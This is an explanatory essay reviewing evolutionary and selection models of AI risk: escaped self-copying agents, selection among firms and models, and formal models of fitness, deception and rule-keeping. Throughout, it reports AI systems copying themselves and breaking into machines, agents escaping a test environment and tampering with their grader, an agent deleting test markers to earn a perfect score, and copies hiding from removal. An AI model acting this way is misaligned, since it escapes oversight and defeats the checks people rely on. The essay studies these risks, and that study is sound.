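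Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by breaking into other machines. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes a transition to an ecosystem possible. A reader of Boudry's second essay thought the boundary had already collapsed when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is strong evidence that agents can escape a test environment. To evolve outside it, they would also have to leave lasting copies that differed from one another and spread at different rates.

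*Evolvable AI* compared AI with Covid, asking whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have always controlled AI systems. The reply accepts the point about the virus but says the comparison was about regulation, since people knew how animal diseases reach humans and could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. This narrower comparison may support regulation, but it is not evidence of how close AI systems are to evolving freely.

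The reply quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry answers that precautionary policies often fail to account for the benefits lost by giving up a technology, as he thinks happened with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The declaration's condition that measures be cost-effective partly meets this objection. Müller and colleagues go further than the declaration by calling planning for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion "the only acceptable action". Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so they disagree mainly about how urgent the danger is and what else to restrict.

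A second letter, by the Indian health researchers Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, asks how a regulator could tell a breeder scenario from an ecosystem. They propose checking an AI system for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something varies them, such as retraining or self-modification.
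- Rewards, sales or the ability to evade controls affect which variants survive.
- It can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or a cloud account.

Rana and Singh also want developers to record which versions descend from which. An observer would need those records to separate the two terms of the Price equation. Rana and Singh would prohibit systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own, which would restrict a self-copying system even if nobody had noticed it evolving.

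### If copies escape

*The Selfish Machine* concedes that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for compute and money could come to resist being switched off. Boudry now thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape human control, by accident or because somebody releases them.

An escaped AI system would start out more like a feral animal than a wild one. The review *Getting Back to Nature* reports that domestication can make animals and plants less able to thrive in nature, yet many have established feral populations. A reader of Boudry's essay wrote that feral dogs, though often more aggressive than pets, keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors. Escaped AI systems might likewise stay fairly docile at first, and how long this lasted would depend on how quickly their copies changed.

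Trying to remove escaped AI copies could speed up their evolution. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a million ordinary copies have escaped, along with ten that are better at hiding. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the others, and the survivors multiply twentyfold before the next sweep.

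| After sweep and regrowth | Ordinary copies | Copies that hide well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 100 | 200,100 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 41,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 100,000 | 101,600 |

The total falls for three rounds, and the sweeps appear to be working. They would have worked without the ten unusual copies, since the ordinary population shrinks by 80% a round. Containment is therefore much more likely to succeed against identical copies than against copies that vary.

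Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely kill off their hosts. In the table, defenders who learned to find the hidden copies after the third round could still eliminate them. Boudry mentions that early humans were an exception, because they drove several large animal species to extinction. He replies that feral AI systems would face capable, obedient ones as well as people. This reply holds only if the obedient systems are about as capable as the feral ones and stay obedient.

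AI systems that escape human control would not necessarily evolve by blind selection. *The Selfish Machine* suggests that intelligent systems would plan their own development, much as people now plan the development of their crops. This would limit the role of natural selection, but it gives people little reassurance because the AI systems would make the plans.

### Is the argument circular?

Selection arguments can be circular in several places, and *The Selfish Machine* raises this problem for deception. Hendrycks and others worry that a selfish system will understand how people are selecting and hide its motives, but a system that does this must already be selfish. The objection holds if deception is meant to explain where selfishness comes from, but not if some systems become selfish for another reason, such as a fault in training, and deception only explains why they survive.

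Boudry and Friederich would not call this Darwinian unless selfishness built up gradually over many generations. That requirement seems too strong, because in variational change a type can go from rare to common without any individual changing, as the hoarders did among the 100 agents.

The definition of selfishness can also make the conclusion too easy. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Book, uses a definition much like Hendrycks's, except that propagation must always come at the expense of others. Whatever selection favours propagates, so the only thing left to prove is that it does so at the expense of others. Boudry and Friederich give the example of cocker spaniels, whose genes spread because people like floppy ears. Saying that the genes manipulate breeders would add nothing to this explanation. For AI systems that understand their own situation, Boudry and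 Friederich offer a definition that doesn't depend on counting copies: such a system is selfish if its continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want.

Something can spread at people's expense without being selfish in that sense, as parasites do. Ramsey and Tao published *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* in *Philosophy of Science* in 2026.

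The most serious circularity arises if fitness just means growth in resources, because selection then favours resource-gatherers by definition. The argument therefore needs a separate trait, such as keeping machines after a job has finished, that causes the growth and does not merely accompany it.

Suppose 100 agents differ in whether they are accurate and whether they hoard compute. Customers care only about accuracy, so the number of accurate agents grows by a factor of 1.5 and the number of inaccurate ones stays the same, whether or not they hoard.

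| Type of agent | Number at the start | Growth factor | Number after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, hoards | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Accurate, frugal | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Inaccurate, hoards | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Inaccurate, frugal | 40 | 1.0 | 40 |

Hoarders increase from 50 to 70, a factor of 1.4, while frugal agents increase from 50 to 55, a factor of 1.1. The selection term of the Price equation for hoarding is positive, and the hoarders' share will keep rising towards 80%. Yet hoarding has no effect on growth, since equally accurate agents grow in number at the same rate whether or not they hoard.

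The forecast that hoarding will spread is correct in this case, but developers could retrain their accurate agents to release spare compute without losing any customers. If the agents were accurate because of the spare compute, a developer who did this would lose customers to rivals who didn't, and breeding frugal agents would probably require a rule that applied to all developers.

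## 2023 to 2026: whether selection acts on AI systems or on firms and people

Müller and Boudry disagree about how far people control the copying of AI systems, but both treat selection as acting on the systems themselves. Selection could also act on firms that use AI, on states, or on groups of people and AI that work together, and the forecast depends on which. For example, a firm that hands decisions to AI can outgrow its rivals even if they all use the same model. Resources then pass to AI even though no resource-seeking system has spread.

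The main candidates for the unit of selection differ in what they pass on and in what makes them grow:

| Unit | What a new copy takes over | How faithful the copy is | What makes the unit grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training | Exact, until somebody retrains them | People run the model or build on it |
| Prompts and surrounding software | Instructions, tools and stored memories | Exact, though users edit them freely | Good results lead users to reuse them |
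| Product | A name, a price and a set of features | Loose, since the model behind the name may change | Sales |
| Firm | Routines and staff | Good from year to year, poor between firms | Reinvested profit and outside investment |
| State | Laws and institutions | Good over time, loose when other states imitate them | Wealth, population and military strength |
| Human–AI group | A way of working and the AI that supports it | Depends on who arranges the handover | Joint success of the people and the AI |

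Firms and states usually expand instead of having offspring, but selection can still change their shares of all resources.

### Models, prompts and products

Christiano counted training as a kind of selection. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as development, like an organism growing up. The unit is then a finished model and the models descended from it. Reproduction includes fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) and distillation (training one model to imitate another). These lineages form a Darwinian population if new models inherit much from their parents and if success in use makes people more likely to keep a model or build on it. Both conditions are assumptions, and they concern a model's overall success, which need not depend on gathering resources.

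Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied inheritance in the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Models from the same family resemble one another, but two models adapted from the same parent tend to be more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would make them less alike. If each adapted version changes 10 of its parent's 100 traits, and the changes fall on different traits, the two siblings differ from each other in 20 traits and from their parent in 10. If eight of the changes are the same in both, the siblings differ in only four. People seem to be changing many models in the same ways.

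In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) doubts that AI has the features natural selection usually works with, such as large populations, a regular source of truly new variation, and generations in which some variants die out. Hugging Face does have a large population of models with lines of descent. But its family trees record which models people adapt, not which they abandon or how much compute each uses, so they can't show whether any trait is spreading through differences in growth.

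People also decide what counts as success. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out that models with high benchmark scores attract more use and funding, and so have more descendants. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) identifies the selection pressure on AI designs as researchers' intuitions, their choice of benchmarks and peer review.

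A prompt can spread without the model's weights. Lo and Zhao list an agent's configuration among the things later versions can inherit, and in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the prompts evolve. If a company replaces its model but keeps its instructions, a rule such as "never release a rented machine" can outlast several models.

A pattern of behaviour can pass between models that share no weights. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat showed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it. Sydney did not have to want anything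 for publicity to spread the pattern or for developers to suppress it.

Products are harder to track, because a vendor can change the model and keep the name. An assistant may gain millions of customers while its original weights fall out of use. Sales figures alone therefore can't show which kind of AI system is spreading.

### Two firms, one model

Suppose two firms each spend £100 million a quarter and use the same AI model. Firm A lets the AI direct 80% of its spending and grows by 10% a quarter. Firm B lets it direct 20% and grows by 5%.

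| Quarter | Firm A spends (£m) | Firm B spends (£m) | AI directs (£m) | People direct (£m) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 20 | 673 | 265 | 591 | 347 | 63% |
| 40 | 4,526 | 704 | 3,762 | 1,468 | 72% |

After 20 quarters AI directs 63% of all spending, although neither firm has changed its policy and the model has not changed and has no goals. The Price equation, applied to firms, attributes the whole rise of 13 percentage points to selection. Applied to AI models, it gives a selection term of zero, because there is only one model and so no variation. AI's share of spending cannot exceed 80%, the share firm A delegates, unless some firm delegates more than that.

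Firm B might instead copy firm A, as Alchian thought firms often do. If it adopts the 80% policy at the end of the twentieth quarter, AI's share rises to 80%. Selection then accounts for 13 of the 30 percentage points gained and imitation for the other 17. Those 17 points belong to the transmission term because firm B itself has changed.

The example assumes a generous growth gap, since 10% a quarter is 46% a year. If the firms grow by 2% and 1% a quarter, AI's share after 20 quarters is only 53%. Delegation may also accompany faster growth without causing it, as hoarding did among the accurate agents. In that case, firm B could copy whatever makes firm A grow and still keep its own managers.

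Selection among AI systems and selection among firms can also work against each other. Suppose two other firms run 100 agents each. Hoarders, which keep spare compute, make up 80 of the agents in the first firm and 20 in the second. Managers in both firms dislike the bills for spare compute, so hoarders multiply more slowly than frugal agents. Each round, hoarders multiply by 1.3 and frugal agents by 1.4 in the first firm, compared with 1.0 and 1.1 in the second. After one round, the hoarders' share has fallen from 80% to 78.8% in the first firm and from 20% to 18.5% in the second. Across both firms it has risen from 50% to 51.7%, because the firm with more hoarders is growing faster. The rise is temporary because the first firm's frugal agents multiply fastest of all. If nothing else changes, hoarders are a minority again by the nineteenth round.

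### Competition between human groups

In Assadi's account, human societies competed with one another, and farming spread because the societies that practised it won land. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad or involve AI.

He uses his three possible ways of stopping such competition (a world government, strong agreements and technology that favours defence) in a rough calculation. Anyone who thinks an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three are absent can estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities that each is absent, given that the earlier ones are. With made-up figures of 70%, 60% and 50%, the result is 21%. This is a lower bound, because a world government could exist and still fail to stop competition. Getting the bound below 1% would require each figure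 to be about 20%, which means being fairly confident that each condition would be met. The calculation sets aside the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

Assadi's example of an agreement without a central authority is the fishing community of Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and enforced these rules themselves. Fishers can see who is in which spot, but a firm can't easily see how many decisions its rivals leave to AI.

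Machines, such as robots that rival states build together, might enforce agreements instead. Assadi warns that one side could sabotage the design. A 2015 programming contest asked for software that would cheat while appearing to verify nuclear warheads honestly. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead.

AI could also help people choose their future. Assadi points out that a highly capable AI system need not age, could keep exact records of its goals, and could return to an earlier version if those goals drifted. This would keep the transmission term of the Price equation near zero. It would protect people's choices only if they had chosen the goals well at the start and systems with other goals did not outgrow those that kept them.

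He concedes that choice and imitation shape the modern world more than selection does. The two-firm example suggests why, since selection took five years to move AI's share by 13 points, and both firms would probably have replaced their AI systems several times by then.

### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why competition between firms and states could harm people more in the future than it has in the past. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, wages have stayed near 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Workers earn money by being useful, and firms then compete for that money.

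If AI takes over the work, this connection weakens. Firms that keep close human oversight fall behind, and investors prefer firms whose workforce can be copied for the price of compute. People who expect automation are also discouraged from learning skills, which makes later automation more attractive. So the owners of firm A might find it hard to return to human management after 20 quarters, because few people would still know how to do the work.

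States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which needs its citizens' consent less. A government with automated police and armed forces would also have less reason to fear that its staff might refuse an order. Competition between states pushes them to delegate decisions to AI, since a country that relies on human decisions may lose influence to one that does not.

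They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the two-firm example, people direct about 3.5 times as much spending after 20 quarters as at the start, but total spending has grown 4.7-fold, so their loss is only relative. It can become absolute for things in fixed supply. If the price of land rises in step with total spending, the spending that people direct buys about a quarter less land than before.

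Kulveit and colleagues argue that, as in Critch's production web, institutions may stop depending on people even if every AI system does what its user asks. They describe a chain of incentives and illustrate it with history, but do not estimate how fast each step would happen.

### Owners, buyers and law

Critics can reply that people still set the conditions for firms' growth. If Firm A's owners take out enough profit to hold its growth at 5%, AI's share stays at 50%. Buyers can also prefer firms with human staff, and laws can limit what firms delegate to AI.

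Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these powers rest on what people earn and on how much governments need them. Buyers who have lost their wages have little influence over firms. They discuss how shares in AI companies or payments from the state could replace wages. But state payments make citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on their taxes, which could move the problem from the economy to politics.

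Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the disempowerment scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or status organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did in their 2023 dispute over AI. Workers displaced by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ, so he doubts that disempowerment would be global.

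The objection works well against the claim that people would remain passive. It is weaker as a forecast that resistance would succeed, since Jedlička accepts that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. Differences between regions give cautious societies room to act, but they also supply the variation that selection among states requires. Caution would then survive only if cautious states did not lose too much influence.

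A trait can also spread among states without helping any of them win. Jedlička notes that the United States once had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges, and that the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one of them standard. If a country that relies heavily on AI wins a war or a trade dispute, other countries may adopt its practices even if AI contributed little to the victory.

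### Humans and AI as one individual

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that people and AI could combine into one unit, a single "evolutionary individual", as two kinds of microbe did when they formed the first complex cells, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Early signs include AI's influence on whom people meet and hire, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. In the combined unit, people might provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

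Selection could act on human-AI pairs only if the pairs had descendants that resembled them. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that a simple way to achieve this would be to copy the algorithms from parents' devices to their children's. Children would then inherit a working relationship with AI as well as genes.

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes today's language models as having "persistence without descent", because developers keep updating the models and the models do not reproduce independently. *Task Ecologies* counts the same retraining as reproduction. Rainey's description fits a company that replaces each model with the next, which produces one line that changes over time, while reproduction fits a published model that thousands of users adapt, which has many descendants at once.

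Rainey also discusses businesses, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system into a new setting and recruit new staff around it. This would remove the difficulty that Nelson and Winter saw in copying unwritten know-how. Competition would favour the combinations of people and AI that were copied most successfully, and firms would tend to keep employees who complied with the system's decisions.

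Complex cells came from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI. Hochberg thinks such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since the partners in earlier mergers also lost autonomy and those mergers produced stable forms of life.

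The idea is speculative, and the family version would be slow. Ten human generations take about 250 years, while developers replace models within months, and no institution yet makes children inherit their parents' AI. The business version could happen much sooner because it needs no births. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a pair that evolved as a unit would not necessarily think as one.

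### Systems that seek resources, or resources that pass to AI

Selection on weights or prompts can make resource-seeking AI systems common if resource-seeking leads people to copy them. If selection acts on firms instead, AI systems can gain resources whatever their dispositions, even if they are obedient.

Estep describes a related process in which people seek the resources. AI companies raise capital, buy compute and energy, protect their models from theft and improve them. These are nearly the same means that Bostrom expected an AI system to pursue for itself. Estep argues that current language models have no final goal of their own, but that the tendency to pursue these means will gradually pass into them as their owners delegate more to them. His main evidence is that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. That figure measures how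 much work Anthropic has delegated, but does not show that the model has acquired any tendency to gather resources.

The choice of unit also affects which safeguards could work. Retraining the model in the two-firm example to release spare compute would not change AI's share of spending unless the retraining altered the firms' growth. A tax on delegated spending could slow the shift toward AI spending, but it would not remove a resource-seeking system from a firm that already used one. Tests of the model would miss the shift in spending. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision.

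The two processes can reinforce each other, because a system that tries to keep resources controls more of them in a firm where AI already directs 80% of spending.

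## 2026: mathematical models of selection among AI systems

The examples so far assume that hoarders grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. In 2026 several researchers replaced such assumptions with models in which AI systems design their successors, learn, or depend on people for help. Success in all of these models means having more copies or more compute, so they bear on which systems would end up with the resources, even though none includes an agent that sets out to seize anything.

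### Programs that design their successors

In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher proved that, without mutation, a population's average fitness never falls. It rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by the average, which is the Price equation with fitness as the trait. Harris doubts that this result helps with AI, because systems that redesign themselves are far from mutation-free.

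He therefore replaces mutation with a branching tree. Each program designs successors with fixed probabilities, and its descendants never include its ancestors. People cannot choose what a program designs, but they decide how much compute its descendants get. A program's fitness is that amount divided by the program's own compute, so the descendants of a program with fitness 2 get twice the compute it had.

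Fitness need not rise in this model. Suppose there is one original program, and each program can design only one successor. Each program in turn then makes up the whole population, whatever its fitness. Fitness could fall from 1 to ½ to ¼ and keep falling, because there are never two programs to select between. Harris admits that an AI system seems unlikely to keep designing worse successors, though a temporary fall in fitness might be a necessary step towards later success.

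To compare lines of descent, Harris defines a program's lineage exponent. Start with one unit of compute at program n, and let Z(s) be the compute that its descendants hold after s generations. The exponent is

g = limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

A line's exponent is its average growth factor per generation over the long run. A descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's total includes the descendant's. If every program has an exponent, any line whose exponent falls below the original program's will eventually hold a negligible share of compute.

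A program's immediate success can be a poor guide to how much compute its line will eventually hold, as a small tree shows. Suppose the original program has fitness 1 and splits its compute equally between two successors, A and B. A has fitness 3 but can design only programs with fitness 1. B has fitness 2 and designs programs as good as itself. A's line holds 60% of the compute in the second generation, but because its exponent is 1 and B's is 2, its share falls to 0.6% by the tenth.

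The best program in this tree has fitness 3, but average fitness settles at 2. To fix this, Harris adds a condition he calls η-locking (eta-locking), under which every program has at least a fixed probability η of leaving a copy that only ever copies itself. He proves that if reachable fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value and nearly all compute ends up with programs whose fitness is close to that value. The table shows the small tree under this condition, with η at 10%. The original program splits the other 90% between A and B.

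| Generation | Average fitness without locking | Average fitness with locking | Share held by locked copies of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.35 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 1.84 | 2.19 | 30.0% |
| 10 | 1.99 | 2.79 | 79.3% |
| 20 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 99.6% |

Ordinary copies would not be enough, because a copy that behaves like A also gives nine tenths of its compute to weak successors. The compute held by exact copies of A is multiplied by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 each generation, so they die out. For ordinary copying, Harris proves only that the population's long-run growth factor is at least η times the best fitness, a bound that is also 0.3 here.

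This makes locking a hard condition to meet, because an exact copy of a self-designing system would keep designing. Locked copies would most likely come from a developer who keeps running a successful version unchanged. Harris also leaves out communication between systems, alliances, and code borrowed from other lines.

### When fitness and benefit differ

People may give compute to systems that do them little good. Harris therefore treats a program's benefit to people as uncertain even when its fitness is known. If average benefit varies smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, then under locking the population's expected benefit converges to the average benefit of the fittest programs.

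That average could be low. If the fittest programs are assistants that hold people's attention, and people would be better off with slightly less successful ones, the theorem predicts convergence on the worse outcome. If there is no limit to the damage a program can do, expected benefit can also fall without limit while average fitness approaches its maximum. For example, if 99% of compute runs programs worth 1 unit each and 1% runs programs that do 1,000 units of damage each, the average benefit is about −9.

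Harris also considers programs that gain compute by deceiving the people who judge them. He assumes that capability and deception add separately to fitness and that successors inherit them independently. Suppose capability can add up to 2 units and deception up to 1. Only a program with the most of both has a fitness of 3, so under locking the population converges on maximum capability and maximum deception. An equally capable honest program has a fitness of 2, so the ratio of the deceptive program's descendants to the honest program's grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation, or about 58-fold after ten.

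The proof also applies to traits other than deception. If keeping spare machines led people to allot a program more compute, and the other assumptions held, selection would push hoarding to the level that brought the most compute. We can't use the model to find out whether hoarding has this effect, because Harris takes each program's fitness as given.

As a safeguard, he suggests allotting compute by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. He accepts that systems might still find ways to score well without doing what people wanted, but thinks the change would remove the advantage of deceiving human judges.

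### Learning can outrun selection

Lo and Zhao ask how much of a population's change is due to selection and how much to learning, a question Harris does not address. They use Brennan and Lo's model of shared risk, in which a lineage grows fastest if the share of its copies choosing each of two actions equals the probability that the action succeeds.

In their main example, the odds that the first action succeeds change from 40% to 60%. One copy in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage that plays it 60% of the time, and the rest play it 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the growth lost to bad choices has fallen to 1% of its initial level:

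| How the population adapts | What changes each generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Only the shares of the two lineages | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The poorly adapted lineage also closes 10% of its gap by learning, and its copies inherit the improvement | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | The lineage also tries a variant of itself that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, keeping the best of ten | 3.9 |

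Lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the gap has to shrink to a tenth. In the Lamarckian case this takes about 22 generations at 10% per generation (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098). Selection alone is slow because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare, and making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. By contrast, learning works even if no copy starts with the right behaviour.

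Learning also weakens selection. As the poorly adapted lineage improves, the two lineages grow at nearly the same rate, and their shares stop changing. With these odds, learning determines the long-run rate of adaptation if it closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. If AI systems learned from experience that spare compute helps them succeed, and developers carried that lesson into the next version, hoarding could become common within a few generations mainly through learning, as in the example of the 100 agents with learning alone.

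Faster adaptation can also go in the wrong direction. Lo and Zhao suppose that the evaluator selects variants for the wrong target. The lineage then reaches the wrong behaviour as quickly as it would have reached the right one, and its scores improve throughout. Adding more variants speeds this up. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that testers used to detect invented tool use.

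Selection can eventually correct the error, because the lineage with the right behaviour still grows faster, but small errors last longest. If the evaluator aims at 55% when the best share is 60%, the better lineage's advantage is only about 0.5% a generation. If it starts as one copy in 10,000, it would typically need about 1,800 generations to reach half the population, or 450 years at four generations a year. If the evaluator aimed at 50%, the correction would take about 460 generations.

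### Finishing the task or keeping the rule

The "right" behaviour in these models is whatever the environment rewards. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the same mathematics to agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. For example, an agent might finish a job sooner by using machines without permission.

Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%, and every copy in a generation faces the same condition. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80% of copies then choose the task and 20% choose the rule. A lineage whose copies always choose the task lasts five generations on average.

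Selection can preserve some rule-keeping this way, but only weakly. If people reward following the rule in one generation in a thousand, the fastest-growing lineage follows it one time in a thousand. The result also depends on shared risk. In the 80% example, the best share for the task rises to 88% if the outcome is shared in only half of the generations, and to 100% if each customer judges a separate copy.

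An automated scorer that checks only whether a task was completed rewards completion even when the rule was broken, so selection in that test environment favours a lineage that never keeps the rule. Brennan and colleagues use this to interpret the July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish how the agents acquired the behaviour. It suggests, however, that automatic scoring, which Harris recommends, removes one target of deception but introduces another, the scorer itself.

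Brennan and colleagues then compare ways of building the choice into an agent. An agent that gives fixed weights to the task and the rule will break the rule if enough is at stake, as long as its weight on the task is above zero. An agent that counts how often people have rewarded each action in each situation learns to match them, however much is at stake.

But later experience can undo this learning. Suppose the agent has met a situation 100 times and people rewarded the rule every time. It then goes into a test environment that rewards only the task. Starting from an even prior, the share of copies that break the rule after n further encounters is

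(1 + n)/(102 + n)

Half of the copies have broken the rule after 100 encounters, but an evaluator who checks one copy per encounter will more likely than not have seen a violation after 12. If the agent forgets, moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome each time, most copies break the rule within seven encounters, however long the earlier training was.

A hard prohibition avoids this problem because no experience can change it, but this also prevents the agent from discovering a mistake in the rule. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, but caution that these do not show how deployed language models learn.

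### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AI systems that use some of their own resources to help people. They count AI systems in units of compute, so a growing lineage gains a resource by definition. An "aligned" unit spends part of what it earns on a service to people, while a "self-directed" unit spends everything on making more units. Of all the types, the self-directed unit comes closest to a resource-gatherer, though it reinvests what it earns and doesn't take anything by force.

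Even if AI systems depend on people, helpfulness spreads only if people favour the units that helped them. If aligned units make people richer and people then buy more AI of every kind, self-directed lineages gain equally without giving up anything to help.

In the model they can do this after a shared failure, such as a fault in the weights or a power cut that hits a whole lineage at once. Let p be the chance of such a failure in each generation and c the fraction of its earnings that an aligned unit spends on people. People restore aligned units with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. Let k be the lineage's own capacity for recovery, as a fraction of what people provide. If people give no other rewards, the aligned share that grows fastest is

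p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + k)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. The first part is the value of helping as insurance against a failure. The second part grows when people restore the wrong units or when AI systems can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao illustrate the model with a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, which are not estimates from real systems. With those figures, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of human help (s) | Self-recovery (k) | Aligned share that grows fastest |
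|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10.2% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 3.7% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

Even perfect judgement sustains only a fifth of aligned activity, and 85% accuracy sustains none. People can do much better by rewarding units in normal times as well. At 95% accuracy, a reward equal to about 11% of a unit's normal growth offsets what the unit loses by helping, and selection then favours lineages that are aligned all the time.

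The formula assumes that copies choose independently, so a lineage can be partly aligned, but copies of one model may tend to make the same choice. If they all act alike, the lineage must be entirely aligned or entirely unaligned. With 95% accuracy, no self-recovery and no extra rewards, it then grows faster by never helping. The insurance argument is therefore weakest for large numbers of identical copies, which are also the systems most exposed to shared failures.

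The advantage of helping people can also shrink. Systems might invest in their own recovery, and once that protects them more efficiently than helping people does, selection abruptly favors it instead. Growth in the AI population alone can reduce the advantage too, because people's capacity to restore systems is spread over more of them. With perfect accuracy and k at 0.05, the aligned share is about 15%. If the AI population grows fourfold while human capacity stays fixed, k rises to 0.2 and the share drops below 1%.

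People may also stop checking, because checking takes effort and those who don't do it still get most of the benefits. With the figures above and no self-recovery, at least 71% of people would have to check, without making mistakes, for any alignment to survive. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait, which would make it change over human generations. Customers and governments can change their habits much faster, but they have the same reason to leave the checking to others.

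A positive aligned share also doesn't guarantee that people do well, since the remaining self-directed activity may harm them more than the aligned part helps. One safeguard in the model is that AI systems cannot drive the human population to zero if they cannot restore themselves at all, because their own numbers collapse as people's capacity to help declines. Lo and Zhao also find that penalties work only within a range. Weak ones don't deter self-directed behaviour, and very strong ones give AI systems more to gain from looking aligned or evading control than from complying.

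### Beside the theorem about optimal policies

These results and Turner and colleagues' theorem all deal in averages and long-run tendencies, but they average over different things.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it averages over or counts | Conclusion about one system | Conclusion about a population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | An optimal agent in an environment with the right symmetry | Rearrangements of a reward function | Under most of them, it keeps its options open | None |
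| Harris | Locked copies, a ceiling on fitness, and compute that people allot | Running programs, weighted by compute | None | Compute goes to programs near the highest reachable fitness |
| Lo and Zhao on adaptation | Copies share each generation's outcome | Outcomes over many generations | Learning and search carry its lineage towards the evaluator's target | Learning and search can change behaviour faster than selection |
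| Brennan and colleagues | Shared outcomes, and only rewarded copies reproduce | Situations and outcomes | A probability of finishing the task | The fastest-growing lineage matches how often each action is rewarded |
| Lo and Zhao on coexistence | Shared failures, and people who choose which units to restore | Failures and normal generations | A probability of helping people | Helpfulness lasts only with accurate help and continued dependence |

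Turner and colleagues derive their conclusion from the layout of the environment, without assuming that agents benefit from going to the hub. The selection models instead assume from the start which agents have an advantage. Harris assigns each program its fitness, and Lo and Zhao assume that a unit that helps people has less left for copying. They then prove which behaviour spreads, how fast, and whether it lasts. These results are informative about resource acquisition only if someone can measure those advantages in real systems.

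The hub example shows how the two kinds of theorem fit together. For a very patient agent, 18 of the 24 ways of arranging the rewards lead to the hub and 6 lead to shutdown. Suppose a developer starts one lineage with each arrangement. If shutdown is permanent and every other system leaves one copy, only the 18 lineages that avoid shutdown remain after one round.

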